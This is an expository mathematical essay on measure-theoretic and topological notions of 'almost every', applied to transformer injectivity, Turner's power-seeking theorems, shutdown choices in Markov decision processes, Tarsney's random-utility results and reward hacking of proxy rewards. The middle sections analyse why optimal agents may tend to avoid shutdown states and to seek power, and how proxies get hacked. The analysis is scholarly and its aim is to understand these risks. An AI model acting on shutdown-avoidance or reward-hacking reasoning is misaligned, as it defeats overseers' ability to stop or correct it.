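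Boeken and colleagues extend the exact result to a much wider class of models by showing that the relevant probabilities are analytic in the parameters. In that class, the unfaithful parameters are null and the faithful ones are open and dense. So some algorithms find the right answer in the limit of infinite data for an open and dense set of models. This is compatible with the earlier simulations, which concern how much data an algorithm needs.

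### Collisions in language models

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem about analytic functions to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, the last-token state, from which it predicts the next token. The exceptional parameters are those for which two different prompts produce exactly the same last-token state, which is called a *collision*.

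For a given pair of prompts, the squared distance between their states is an analytic function of the parameters if the network's components are analytic. Common activation functions such as GELU are analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. When the distance is analytic, the pair's collision set is null if at least one parameter setting gives the prompts different states. If the prompts end in different tokens or have different lengths, we can find such a setting by switching off everything except the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens and positions) and choosing different vectors for the two endings. If they differ only earlier, we can set one attention head to copy information from the first position where they differ to the last position. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are finitely many pairs, so the union of their collision sets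 is also null.

Developers usually draw the initial parameters from a distribution with a density, which gives the collision set probability zero. The probability stays zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps, for step sizes between 0 and 1 and any choice of training batches. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the determinant of this map's derivative is analytic and is nonzero when all parameters are zero, so it is nonzero almost everywhere. Where it is nonzero, the map is locally invertible, so only a null set of starting points can land in any given null set. The parameters therefore still have a density after each step.

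von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, adds that the collision-free parameters are open and dense, unless some pair of prompts collides at every parameter setting. He also points out that weight clipping and low-precision updates fall outside the argument. Clipping weights to the range from −1 to 1, for example, turns every weight above 1 into exactly 1, so it can move a set of positive volume into a null set.

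Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly, by comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts from four datasets. They counted two states as equal if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and found no collisions in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Their algorithm for recovering prompts from the states at every position of a layer reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small. Storing the weights in 4 or 8 bits caused no collisions. When von Strauss instead rounded the activations (the numbers passed between layers) to 4 bits, he found a few collisions, mostly in deeper layers.

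These tests matter because the theorem assumes real numbers, while computers store parameters and states with finite precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes this when it extends the result to the probabilities a model outputs. The parameter settings that a computer can store form a finite set, which is itself null. Finite precision also makes some collisions unavoidable. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096 numbers, so at 32 bits each it has at most 2^131,072 possible values. The model accepts prompts of 8,000 tokens, and there are more than 2^135,000 of these, so some of them share a state.

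## Generic reward functions in finite Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and a fixed discount rate, two policies tie when the reward function satisfies a linear equation. The solutions of such an equation are the simplest case of the zero sets in the previous section, so ties are negligible in both measure and category. We cannot use either notion to identify the policy that is best for most reward functions, because each candidate is usually best on a set that contains a ball and so is not negligible.

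### The value of a policy

In a Markov decision process, a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. With a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1, a reward received t steps later is worth γ^t times as much as the same reward now.

Suppose a robot begins in a state called start. It can shut down and stay in the state off forever, or it can walk into a hall. From the hall it goes to one of three end states, X, Y or Z, and stays there. The *discounted visit distribution* of a policy gives each state a weight, which is the sum of γ^t over the times t that the robot spends there. If γ is 0.9 and the robot shuts down, start has weight 1 and off has weight 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9. If it goes to X, start has weight 1, the hall 0.9 and X 8.1. The weights add up to 10 in both cases, and in general to 1/(1 − γ).

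The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, which is the dot product of its visit distribution and the reward vector. Shutting down has value r(start) + 9r(off), and going to X has value r(start) + 0.9r(hall) + 8.1r(X). The value is linear in the rewards but not in the discount rate.

### Ties at a fixed discount rate

Two policies with visit distributions f and g tie when (f − g)·r = 0. If f and g differ, the reward functions that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane through the origin. The robot has four possible visit distributions from start, so there are six pairs and six hyperplanes. Any finite process has finitely many policies and starting states, so it has finitely many of these hyperplanes, and their union is closed, null and nowhere dense. For any fixed γ, almost every reward function therefore has a single optimal visit distribution from each state, and so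 does a generic one.

The optimal policy need not be unique. Two policies that both shut the robot down at start may differ in the action they assign to the hall. They have the same visit distribution from start, so they have the same value at start under every reward function.

Turner and colleagues derive the measure half of this result from the topology. A hyperplane is convex and has no interior, and a convex set without interior has zero volume. Convexity is essential, since a fat Cantor set also has no interior but has positive volume.

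### Ties at some discount rate

It doesn't follow that almost every reward function avoids ties at all discount rates, because there are uncountably many discount rates and an uncountable union of null sets can have positive volume.

After cancelling common terms, shutting down is better than moving on when r(off) > (1 − γ)r(hall) + γM, where M is the largest of the rewards of X, Y and Z. Suppose r(hall) = 0, r(off) = 0.6 and M = 1. The robot then shuts down if γ < 0.6, moves on if γ > 0.6, and is indifferent at 0.6. Raising r(off) to 0.61 moves the tie to 0.61 but does not remove it. There is a tie at some γ between 0 and 1 whenever r(off) lies strictly between r(hall) and M, and these reward functions form an open set. If we draw all the rewards independently from one continuous distribution, r(off) falls between r(hall) and M with probability 7/20.

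The same thing happens in any finite process where the best policy switches as the discount rate γ changes. Suppose one visit distribution is strictly best at one rate and a different one is strictly best at another. Each remains strictly best at its rate after a small enough change in the rewards. Visit distributions vary continuously with γ, so every nearby reward function also has a tie somewhere between the two rates.

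Such ties are rare along the γ axis. Turner and colleagues use Cramer's rule to show that the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, each of degree at most the number of states. Two different such ratios agree at only finitely many values of γ, so for every reward function, the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. In the space of all pairs (r, γ), ties form a null set. The set of reward functions with a tie at some γ is the projection of that null set, and a projection can have volume even when the original set has none. For example, a diagonal line in the plane has no area, but its projection onto an axis has positive length.

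### Shutting down against moving on

Shutting down is strictly better for the robot than moving on when r(off) exceeds (1 − γ)r(hall) + γr(X) and the matching expressions for Y and Z. These three strict linear inequalities define an open convex cone of reward vectors, which contains a ball around the reward function that gives 1 to off and 0 to everything else. Moving on is strictly better on another open set, which contains a ball around the function that gives 1 to X and 0 to everything else. So, as with the fork in the first section, neither behaviour is generic or holds for almost every reward function.

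The fractions again depend on the distribution, so suppose first that it is *exchangeable*, which Tarsney calls symmetric. As γ approaches 1, the time spent in the hall stops mattering, and the robot shuts down only if off has the highest reward of the four final states. Under any exchangeable distribution without ties, the robot shuts down with probability 1/4 and moves on with probability 3/4.

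Counting permutations gives the same answer, since 6 of the 24 ways to assign four different numbers to off, X, Y and Z give the largest number to off. The two methods agree because an exchangeable distribution gives equal weight to all members of an orbit, so the probability of moving on is an average of the shares found by counting within orbits.

When γ is lower, the hall's reward matters too. If we draw the rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutting down is best with probability 1/2 − γ/4. This is 27.5% at γ = 0.9 and approaches 50% as γ approaches 0, because the choice then depends only on the rewards for off and the hall.

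Suppose the designers add a bonus of 0.5 to the reward for off and leave the other draws unchanged. As γ approaches 1, the robot shuts down if r(off) + 0.5 > M, where r(off) is the original draw. This is certain when that draw is above 0.5, which contributes 1/2 to the probability. The smaller draws contribute 15/64. Shutting down is therefore best for 47/64 of reward functions, or about 73%, whereas without the bonus it was best for only a minority.

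### The power-seeking theorems

The theorems of Turner and colleagues are about counts within orbits, not volume or category. The orbits can be of single reward functions or of whole probability distributions over them. A comparison between two actions holds "for most" if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly support it as strictly support its reverse, so at least half of every orbit supports the comparison or is tied.

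We can prove such a comparison by finding a permutation that turns every counterexample into a supporting case. For the robot, the permutation swaps the rewards of off and X. If off had the strictly highest reward before the swap, X has it afterwards. Different counterexamples become different supporting cases, so there are at least as many supporting cases as counterexamples. The argument needs no measure on goal space beyond counting within an orbit, and it works even for a distribution concentrated on a single reward function. Only the lemmas about ties need absolute continuity.

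The bonus for shutting down does not contradict the theorems. The orbit of that distribution has six members, one for each state that could receive the bonus. As γ approaches 1, shutting down is the more likely choice only in the member that gives the bonus to the off state, which is the member a designer deliberately chooses by building in the bonus.

The main theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, for which only the long-run pattern matters, meaning the share of time spent in each state. Suppose one set of achievable patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and the remaining patterns worth considering share no states with either. Then for most reward functions, the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal pattern. It follows that if such agents can reach several states where they could remain forever, they tend not to settle in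 any particular one. Shutdown is often modelled as such a state. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single game-over state, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible long-run patterns, so for most reward functions it is better not to die immediately.

The theorem is about where agents end up, so it doesn't rule out passing through a state on the way. A second result covers every discount rate but requires the branches to match step by step. The robot example doesn't meet this condition, because the hall delays the arrival at X, Y or Z by one step.

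Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the best value the agent can achieve from it, averaged over a distribution of reward functions, after rescaling and leaving out the state's own reward. With independent uniform rewards, off has power 1/2 and the hall has power 3/4, the expected maximum of one draw and of three, so moving on is power-seeking. However, power-seeking actions are not always optimal for most reward functions. In one of their environments, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the alternative to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. This can happen because power is an average, so a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

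A guarantee of "at least half" is weak when there are thousands of ways to survive and one way to die. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthen it in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If n permutations each turn every counterexample into a supporting case, and no two of them produce the same case, then every orbit contains at least n times as many supporting cases as counterexamples. The robot has three such permutations, which swap off with X, Y or Z, and its count of 18 to 6 equals the bound.

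Turner and Tadepalli also drop the assumption that agents are optimal. Their result applies to any decision procedure that can be redirected from one set of outcomes to another by permuting its parameters. Procedures that maximise utility or pick end states at random qualify, but one that always makes the same choice does not. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, they compare the "down" action with the four other opening actions for a player who greedily maximises the first reward. In every orbit, at least four times as many members favour one of those four actions over "down" as favour "down" over all four.

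These theorems do have a modest consequence for null and meager sets. Suppose a set of reward functions contains at least one member of every orbit. Its copies under the finitely many permutations of the states then cover all of reward space. If the set were null, its copies and their union would be null too, which is impossible. The same argument shows that the set can't be meager. A property that holds for most reward functions in the theorems' sense is therefore never negligible, although its negation may not be negligible either.

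### Do permutations predict behaviour?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that the argument for catastrophe needs agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which the theorems do not show. An agent with power in the theorems' sense is well placed to pursue whatever goals it has, and these could include helping people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 would gather resources at the expense of others, and say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

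Another objection is about how the theorems count states. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If nine such states replace the robot's off state, and it can stay in any of them, then in the limit as γ approaches 1, the probability that the highest reward is in an end state reached by moving on is 3/12, down from 3/4. By the theorems' reasoning, most agents would now choose Dreamland.

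If this prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to make agents stop. If it isn't, presumably because a sophisticated agent would value nearly identical dreams almost equally, then permuting their rewards independently was a mistake. The original count also permutes the rewards of the other end states independently, so it needs a separate justification for assuming that those rewards vary freely. A count of permutations depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

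An agent also acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 permutations of these values, 18 make a crime the best option, the same proportion as in the robot example. That doesn't mean this person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. An orbit is evidence about how an agent will behave only if its training could easily have produced the other members.

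Turner and colleagues accept that designers make some members of an orbit more likely than others, but say it may be hard to specify members that don't reward harmful power-seeking. The theorems cannot determine how likely such power-seeking is, because they do not model training. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a trained agent need not pursue the reward function used to train it.

### Random utility functions

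Tarsney wants a result that does not depend on discounted rewards or on a particular kind of environment. His agents choose between branches of a decision tree, where each branch offers a set of lotteries over final outcomes. Their utility functions come from a symmetric, regular distribution that gives probability zero to complete indifference between outcomes.

If one branch offers all the lotteries of another and others besides, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger branch. Suppose the robot's hall also has a door to the off state, and that delay does not reduce the return. Three quarters of random agents then strictly prefer the hall under any symmetric distribution without ties. The other quarter like the off state best and are indifferent between shutting down now and later. If these agents toss a coin, 7/8 of all agents enter the hall.

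A stronger condition gives a true "almost every" result. Suppose every lottery in the smaller branch lies in the interior of the larger branch's set, so that from each of them the larger branch allows a small shift of probability between any two outcomes. Then every agent with a non-constant utility function strictly prefers the larger branch. The constant utility functions form a single line through the cube, which is null and nowhere dense.

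Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely meet this condition, since most actions close off some possibilities. He thinks his results are more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty.

He also proves that no complete ranking of branches by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof uses two branches with the same four possible outcomes, where the result stays partly random whatever the agent does. In the first branch, the agent can choose one outcome to rule out, and the others each have probability 1/3. In the second, it can choose one outcome to raise to probability 1/2, and the others each have probability 1/6.

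| Utilities of the four outcomes | Rule one out | Raise one | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 | Rule one out |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Raise one |

Every permutation of a row gives the same answer, so the answer differs between whole orbits. Two symmetric distributions, one concentrated near the first kind of utility function and the other near the second, lead to opposite conclusions about most agents, even though both can have positive density everywhere. The robot example avoids this problem because each option leads to one outcome with certainty, so only the ranking of the outcomes matters. When the options are lotteries, symmetry alone may not determine what most goals favour.

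Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also assumes randomly selected desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion about power. Instrumental rationality does create biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards preserving one's desires. But in a comment on a draft, Gallow notes that these considerations can conflict. An action that leads to many later choices is favoured because more plans pass through it, but disfavoured because those plans tend to leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger in the decision under discussion. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans may reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

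Tarsney replies that the claim that power is useful for most goals still has some truth. His results show that many agents would give something up or take a risk to gain power. He does not argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be random, so his results describe a default that training may or may not change.

### Hackable pairs of reward functions

The same geometry helps compare two reward functions. Designers often train an agent on a *proxy*, a reward function that stands in for the one they care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the value of one and lowers the value of the other. In their setting, rewards depend on the action as well as the state.

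In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic more reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which have twice the true reward.

Their main theorem covers sets of policies that contain an open set, such as the set of all policies that may randomise between actions, or the set of policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best. On such a set, an unhackable pair of reward functions must either rank all the policies identically or include a reward function that is indifferent between all of them. The policies' visit distributions over state-action pairs include an open region whose dimension is the number of states times one less than the number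 of actions. Value under each reward function is linear on this region, so it has a constant gradient there. Unless one gradient is zero or the two are positive multiples of each other, some small step in the region raises one value and lowers the other.

This theorem also implies that if d is at least 2, the unhackable pairs form a null, nowhere dense set in the space of all pairs. The reason is that two directions v and w can be parallel only if v₁w₂ = v₂w₁, a polynomial equation that most pairs violate. A proxy and a true reward drawn from a joint distribution with a density are therefore hackable with probability one. When d = 1 (one state and two actions), however, two reward functions are unhackable whenever they agree on the better action.

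Skalse and colleagues prove a different result for finite sets of policies. If the set contains at least two policies with different visit distributions, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it and does not give every policy in the set the same value. Their proof changes the reward function continuously until one of its strict preferences becomes a tie, so the partner lies on a tie hyperplane. Two reward functions without ties form a hackable pair if they rank any two policies differently, so these non-equivalent unhackable pairs also lie in a null, nowhere dense set.

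Equivalent pairs of reward functions are common if we consider only policies that don't randomise. In a process with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues find that reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 strict orderings of the four such policies. If we draw two reward functions independently from any distribution with a density, they therefore produce the same ordering with probability at least 1/12. If policies may randomise, the probability is zero.

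Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable". The derivation supports this for learning errors that have a density, but it doesn't show how much harm hacking can do. They describe their definition as arguably too strict and suggest counting only pairs of policies whose true values differ by more than some threshold.

A simple bound shows how much the threshold matters. If the proxy differs from the true reward by at most ε for every state and action, then a policy change that raises the proxy value can lower the true value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2, while the maximum possible value is 10.

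## Prevalence: "almost every" in function spaces

The previous section's claims about almost every reward function relied on volume in n-dimensional space, where n is the number of states. The space of utility curves over shares of a cake has no useful notion of volume. *Prevalence* is a substitute that keeps many properties of full measure but has a much weaker connection to probability.

### Why function spaces have no volume

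Volume in n dimensions doesn't change when we shift a set, and every ball has a positive, finite volume. No measure on the space of continuous curves over the interval from 0 to 1 has both properties, if the distance between two curves is the largest gap between them. The ball of radius ε around the zero curve contains infinitely many open balls of radius ε/4 that don't overlap. To find their centers, we split the interval into infinitely many pieces (1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, and so on) and choose, for each piece, a curve that rises to a peak of height ε/2 inside it and is zero elsewhere. Any two of these curves are ε/2 apart, so the small balls around them don't overlap. The small balls are shifted copies of each other, so a shift-invariant measure gives them all the same value. If the large ball has finite measure, that value must be zero.

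Because the space has a countable dense subset, countably many balls of radius ε/4 cover it, so the whole space also has measure zero. A shift-invariant measure on this space is therefore either zero everywhere or infinite on every ball. Hunt and colleagues give this argument for every infinite-dimensional Banach space (a complete vector space with a notion of length) that has a countable dense subset. The argument fails in n dimensions because a ball of radius ε/4 has 1/4^n of the volume of the large ball, so at most 4^n of them fit inside without overlapping.

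A weaker requirement is that shifting a null set always gives another null set. In n dimensions, a bell curve satisfies this because it has the same null sets as volume. In infinite dimensions, a bell curve can fail it badly. Suppose an agent assigns utilities to outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the squares of the utilities have a finite sum. All such lists of utilities form the space ℓ², where the distance between two lists is the square root of the sum of their squared differences.

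Suppose we draw the utilities independently, the n-th from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/n². If we multiply the n-th utility by n², the averages converge to 0 with probability one. If we first add a bonus of 1/n², or one standard deviation, to the n-th utility, the averages converge to 1 instead. The original and shifted distributions are therefore *mutually singular*, meaning that they assign probability one to disjoint sets. With only ten outcomes, the same bonuses would leave the null sets unchanged. Choosing another measure doesn't solve the problem. Hunt and colleagues note that if a measure on such an infinite-dimensional space satisfies the weaker requirement that shifts preserve null sets, and the space is a countable union of sets of finite measure, then the measure is zero everywhere.

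### Shy sets and probes

In 1972 J. P. R. Christensen published a definition of "negligible" that needs no measure on the whole space. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke independently found the same idea twenty years later. In an addendum, they acknowledge Christensen's work and explain that the two definitions are equivalent in spaces with a countable dense subset.

A set is *compact* if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. In finitely many dimensions, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones. A *Borel* set is one that can be built from open sets by countable unions, countable intersections and complements. A Borel set S of functions is *shy* if there is a single random function p, drawn from some compact set of functions, such that for every function f, the sum f + p lies in S with probability zero. Any subset of a shy Borel set is also shy, and the complement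 of a shy set is *prevalent*.

In practice, p usually comes from a finite-dimensional family of functions, such as all constants or all polynomials of degree at most 3. Suppose that for every f, f + p has a given property for all p in the family except a set of volume zero. Then the property is prevalent, and the family is a *probe* for it.

For example, the continuous functions on the unit interval with integral zero form a shy set, and the constants are a probe. Adding a constant c to f raises its integral by c, so f + c has integral zero only when c is minus the integral of f. A single value of c has length zero, so almost every continuous function on the unit interval has a nonzero integral.

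Adding a constant to a utility function leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so a claim about preferences needs a probe other than the constants. Suppose an agent chooses between half a cake for certain and a share drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent is indifferent if u(1/2) equals the integral of u. Adding cx² to u adds c/4 to u(1/2) and c/3 to the integral, so for every u, exactly one value of c makes the agent indifferent. The multiples of x² are therefore a probe, and almost every continuous utility function gives a strict preference. The earlier result about raised utility curves likewise says that, for any fixed smooth curve v, almost every smooth curve u crosses v, rather than just touching it, wherever they meet.

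A prevalent property need not have an obvious probe. Hunt and colleagues prove that for almost every infinitely differentiable function f on the line, no two of f, f′, f″ and so on are zero at the same point. If only derivatives up to order k are considered, the polynomials of degree at most k are a probe. The full result combines these statements for every k, and Hunt and colleagues did not know whether a single probe would prove it. *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification* (2024) requires a probe in its definition of prevalence, which is therefore narrower than the 1992 definition.

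### Properties of shy sets

Shy sets have the four properties that Hunt and colleagues require of negligible sets. Subsets and translates of shy sets are shy by definition. A shy set S also contains no ball. If it did, we could restrict p to a region that it hits with positive probability and that is small enough to fit inside the ball after translation. For some f, f + p would then land in S with probability one, but shyness requires that probability to be zero.

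For unions, suppose p works for S and q works for T, and draw p and q independently. For any fixed value of q, f + q + p lies in S with probability zero, and for any fixed value of p, it lies in T with probability zero. So p + q works for the union of S and T. For countably many sets, we can choose the k-th perturbation no larger than 1/2^k so that the infinite sum converges.

In n-dimensional space, the shy sets are exactly the null sets. If S is null, a point drawn uniformly from a ball works as p. Conversely, suppose p works for S. For each fixed y, the probability that p + y lies in S is zero. For each fixed p, the set of y for which p + y lies in S has the same volume as S. By Fubini's theorem, the set of all such pairs (p, y) has the same measure whichever variable is integrated first, so S has zero volume.

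In n dimensions a closed ball is compact and has positive volume, but in an infinite-dimensional space every compact set K is shy. To prove this, we need a function v that is not a multiple of any difference between two members of K. For every f, at most one of the functions f + cv then lies in K, so the multiples of v are a probe. For each N, the multiples of these differences by factors between −N and N form a compact set. Compact sets here contain no ball, because a ball contains peaked curves like those above, which have no convergent subsequence. The unsuitable functions are therefore a countable union of nowhere dense sets. By the Baire category theorem, this union is not the whole space, so a suitable v exists.

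Banach showed that a generic continuous function has no slope anywhere, and Brian Hunt proved the same for almost every continuous function. A one-dimensional probe is not enough to prove Hunt's result. If the probe were the multiples of a function g, we could take f(x) = −x·g(x). Then f + λg is (λ − x)·g(x), which has slope −g(λ) at x = λ for every λ between 0 and 1. Hunt's probe uses two functions g and h for which every combination λg + μh has no slope anywhere, except when λ and μ are both zero. If two different functions of the form f + λg + μh had slopes at the same x, their difference would too, which is impossible because it is a nonzero combination of g and h. Each x therefore rules out at most one pair (λ, μ), and it remains to show that the excluded pairs have zero area.

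An agent who always prefers more cake has an increasing utility function, and every increasing function is differentiable at almost every point. Hunt's theorem therefore implies that increasing utility functions form a shy set, but it doesn't show which properties are typical among them. A later section covers the relative version of prevalence that the economists Anderson and Zame developed for convex sets such as this one.

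### A set that is comeager and shy

The set of continuous functions on the unit interval whose integral is a Liouville number is both shy and comeager. It is shy because the Liouville numbers have measure zero, so for any f, adding a constant c gives such an integral only for a null set of c. It is comeager because the Liouville numbers contain the intersection of countably many open dense sets of numbers. For each of these sets, the functions whose integral lies in it form an open set, because the integral depends continuously on the function. They also form a dense set, because adding an arbitrarily small constant can move any integral into the open set of numbers.

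The same conflict arises for preferences. An agent who prefers a whole cake to half a cake, and half a cake to nothing, is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a gamble that gives the whole cake with probability p = (u(1/2) − u(0))/(u(1) − u(0)) and nothing otherwise. Adding a multiple of x(1 − x) to u changes u(1/2) but not u(0) or u(1), so the multiples of x(1 − x) can serve as a probe. For a generic agent of this kind, p is a Liouville number, but for almost every such agent it isn't.

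### Haar meager sets

Another mismatch between the two notions comes from compact sets. Let M be the set of continuous utility curves with infinite positive slope at zero, such as the square root. M is meager. Every curve in M stays at or above its starting value near zero, so M lies in the union, over n, of the sets of curves with u(x) ≥ u(0) for all x up to 1/n. Each of these sets is closed, and it is nowhere dense because an arbitrarily small change to any curve in it can make the curve dip below its starting value near zero.

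M is not shy, however, because it contains a shifted copy of every compact set K of curves. For each x, let ω(x) be the largest value of |f(x) − f(0)| among the curves f in K. Because K is compact, ω is continuous, and ω(0) = 0. If we add ω(x) + √x to every curve in K, each new curve rises by at least √x between 0 and x. Its average slope there is at least 1/√x, which grows without limit as x shrinks. So for any random p, there is some f for which f + p is certain to be in M. By symmetry, the set of curves with slope −∞ at zero, which lies outside M, also contains a shifted copy of every compact set, so M is not prevalent either. Zajíček proved the original result about shifted copies, and *On Haar Meager Sets* (Darji, 2013) uses it to illustrate the difference between meager sets and a closer topological counterpart of shy sets.

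In Darji's definition, a set A is *Haar meager* if there are a Borel set B containing A and a continuous map g from a compact metric space K into the function space such that, for every f, the points k for which f + g(k) lies in B form a meager subset of K. This is the definition of shyness with the random perturbation replaced by a compact family of perturbations and "with probability zero" replaced by "meager". The set M is not Haar meager, since for any such family some shift moves the whole family into M.

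Darji proves that Haar meager sets are always meager, that countable unions of them are Haar meager, and that meager and Haar meager sets coincide in finite-dimensional spaces. But every infinite-dimensional complete space with a countable dense subset contains a closed, nowhere dense set that is not Haar meager.

Haar meagerness removes the mismatch over compact sets, but not the conflict between measure and category. For example, the curves whose integral is not a Liouville number form a prevalent set that is also Haar meager, with the constants from 0 to 1 as the family of perturbations. Jabłońska (2014), in *Remarks on Haar meager sets and Haar null sets*, answers a question of Darji's by constructing examples in several spaces of sequences. One is c₀, the space of sequences that converge to zero, where the distance is the largest difference between corresponding terms. The sequences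 in c₀ whose first term is a Liouville number and whose other terms are all at least zero form a set that is shy and meager but not Haar meager.

### Theorems that fail in infinite dimensions

The previous sections used Fubini's theorem to check a property one coordinate at a time. *Haar null and Haar meager sets* (Elekes and Nagy, 2016) shows that this method can fail for shy sets. Its counterexample uses sequences of integers, but also works in c₀. Let two agents have utilities s and t in c₀, and consider the pairs with 0 ≤ s_n ≤ t_n for every outcome n. For any fixed t, the possible s form a compact set, which is shy. But the set of pairs is not shy, because it contains a shifted copy of every compact set of pairs. For any fixed s with no negative terms, the possible t do not form a shy set. The same example shows that the corresponding theorem fails for Haar meager sets.

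Fubini's theorem can fail for shy sets. Christensen constructed a set in the product of an infinite-dimensional space and a circle whose slices in one direction are all shy, although its complement is also shy. The theorem still holds for slices in a finite-dimensional space, and proofs with probes only need slices of this kind.

Steinhaus's theorem carries over better. On the line, it states that if a measurable set has positive length, the differences between its members include an interval around zero. Elekes and Nagy report that the version for sets that are not shy fails in some groups, but a weaker version is true. In function spaces, where the order of addition doesn't matter, the weaker version gives the full conclusion.

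On the line, any collection of disjoint Borel sets with positive length is countable. *Examples of non-shy sets* (1994) proves that the analogous statement for non-shy sets fails in many spaces that are not locally compact, a class that includes all the infinite-dimensional spaces here. The signs of the utilities give a counterexample in c₀. For each way of assigning a plus or minus sign to every outcome, consider the set of all lists in c₀ in which each utility has its assigned sign and none is zero. This set is not shy, because it contains a shifted copy of every compact set K. If b_n is the largest absolute value of the n-th utility in K, then moving each n-th utility by b_n + 1/n in the assigned direction shifts K into the set. Because K is compact, b_n converges to zero, so the shift is in c₀. Different sign assignments give disjoint sets, and there are uncountably many assignments.

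A probability distribution can give positive probability to only countably many non-overlapping sets. Any distribution on c₀ therefore gives probability zero to some of these sign patterns, although none of them is shy. Pantsulaia (2008) notes more generally that any nonzero measure under which the space splits into countably many pieces of finite measure has a null set that is not shy.

### Prevalence and probability

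Hunt and colleagues recommend prevalence over genericity when one "desires a probabilistic result on the likelihood of a given property". *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) likewise describes prevalence as a probabilistic notion of "almost every". This probabilistic reading is correct in finite dimensions for distributions with a density, but it fails in function spaces.

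The earlier random utilities in ℓ², where the n-th has standard deviation 1/n², have a convergent sum with probability one, even though the lists with convergent sums are negligible in ℓ² in both the prevalence and the topological sense. The random sum converges because the average absolute value of the n-th utility is about 0.8/n², so the absolute values have an expected total of about 1.3. Almost every list in ℓ² has a divergent sum because the multiples of (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) are a probe. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... diverges, at most one multiple can be added to any given list to produce a convergent sum. Divergence is also generic. For each whole number M, the lists whose partial sums all stay between −M and M form a closed set, and adding a tiny multiple of (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) takes any list out of it. Every list with a convergent sum belongs to one of these sets.

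*The gap between probability and prevalence* (Stinchcombe, 2001) proves that every probability distribution on such a space assigns probability one to some shy set. The proof uses the fact that probability distributions on complete spaces with a countable dense subset are *tight*, meaning that for every δ > 0 some compact set has probability at least 1 − δ.

For each positive whole number m, countably many closed balls of radius 1/m cover the space, so we can choose finitely many that contain all but at most δ/2^m of the probability. The compact set consists of the functions that, for every m, lie in at least one of the chosen balls of radius 1/m. This set is closed and has probability at least 1 − δ. It is compact because the space is complete and, for each m, finitely many balls of radius 1/m cover the set.

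Now let δ be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The union of the corresponding compact sets has probability one. In an infinite-dimensional space, each of these sets is shy and nowhere dense, so their union is shy and meager. Its complement is prevalent and comeager, but has probability zero. So however we draw random functions, some generic and prevalent property is one that the functions we draw almost surely lack. Knowing that a property is generic or prevalent therefore doesn't determine the probability of drawing a function that has it.

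Allowing approximate matches doesn't help. Stinchcombe takes independent draws from any distribution and checks, at each stage n, whether any of the first N_n draws lies within a distance r_n of a target function. However slowly r_n shrinks to zero and however fast N_n grows, almost every target is matched at only finitely many stages, with probability one. On the real line, by contrast, draws from a normal distribution with r_n = 1/n and N_n = n³ match every target at all but finitely many stages.

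*Some Genericity Analyses in Nonparametric Statistics* (Stinchcombe, 2002) shows that, for any fixed rate of convergence, a wide class of methods, including splines and neural networks, can approximate only a shy set of target functions at that rate. The usual smoothness assumptions, which guarantee faster rates, therefore restrict attention to a shy set. Stinchcombe warns that such results can mislead, since a set may look small only because the surrounding space is too large. For example, a technique that works only when a population's mean equals its standard deviation fails for almost every pair of values, but this is irrelevant if we know that the two are equal.

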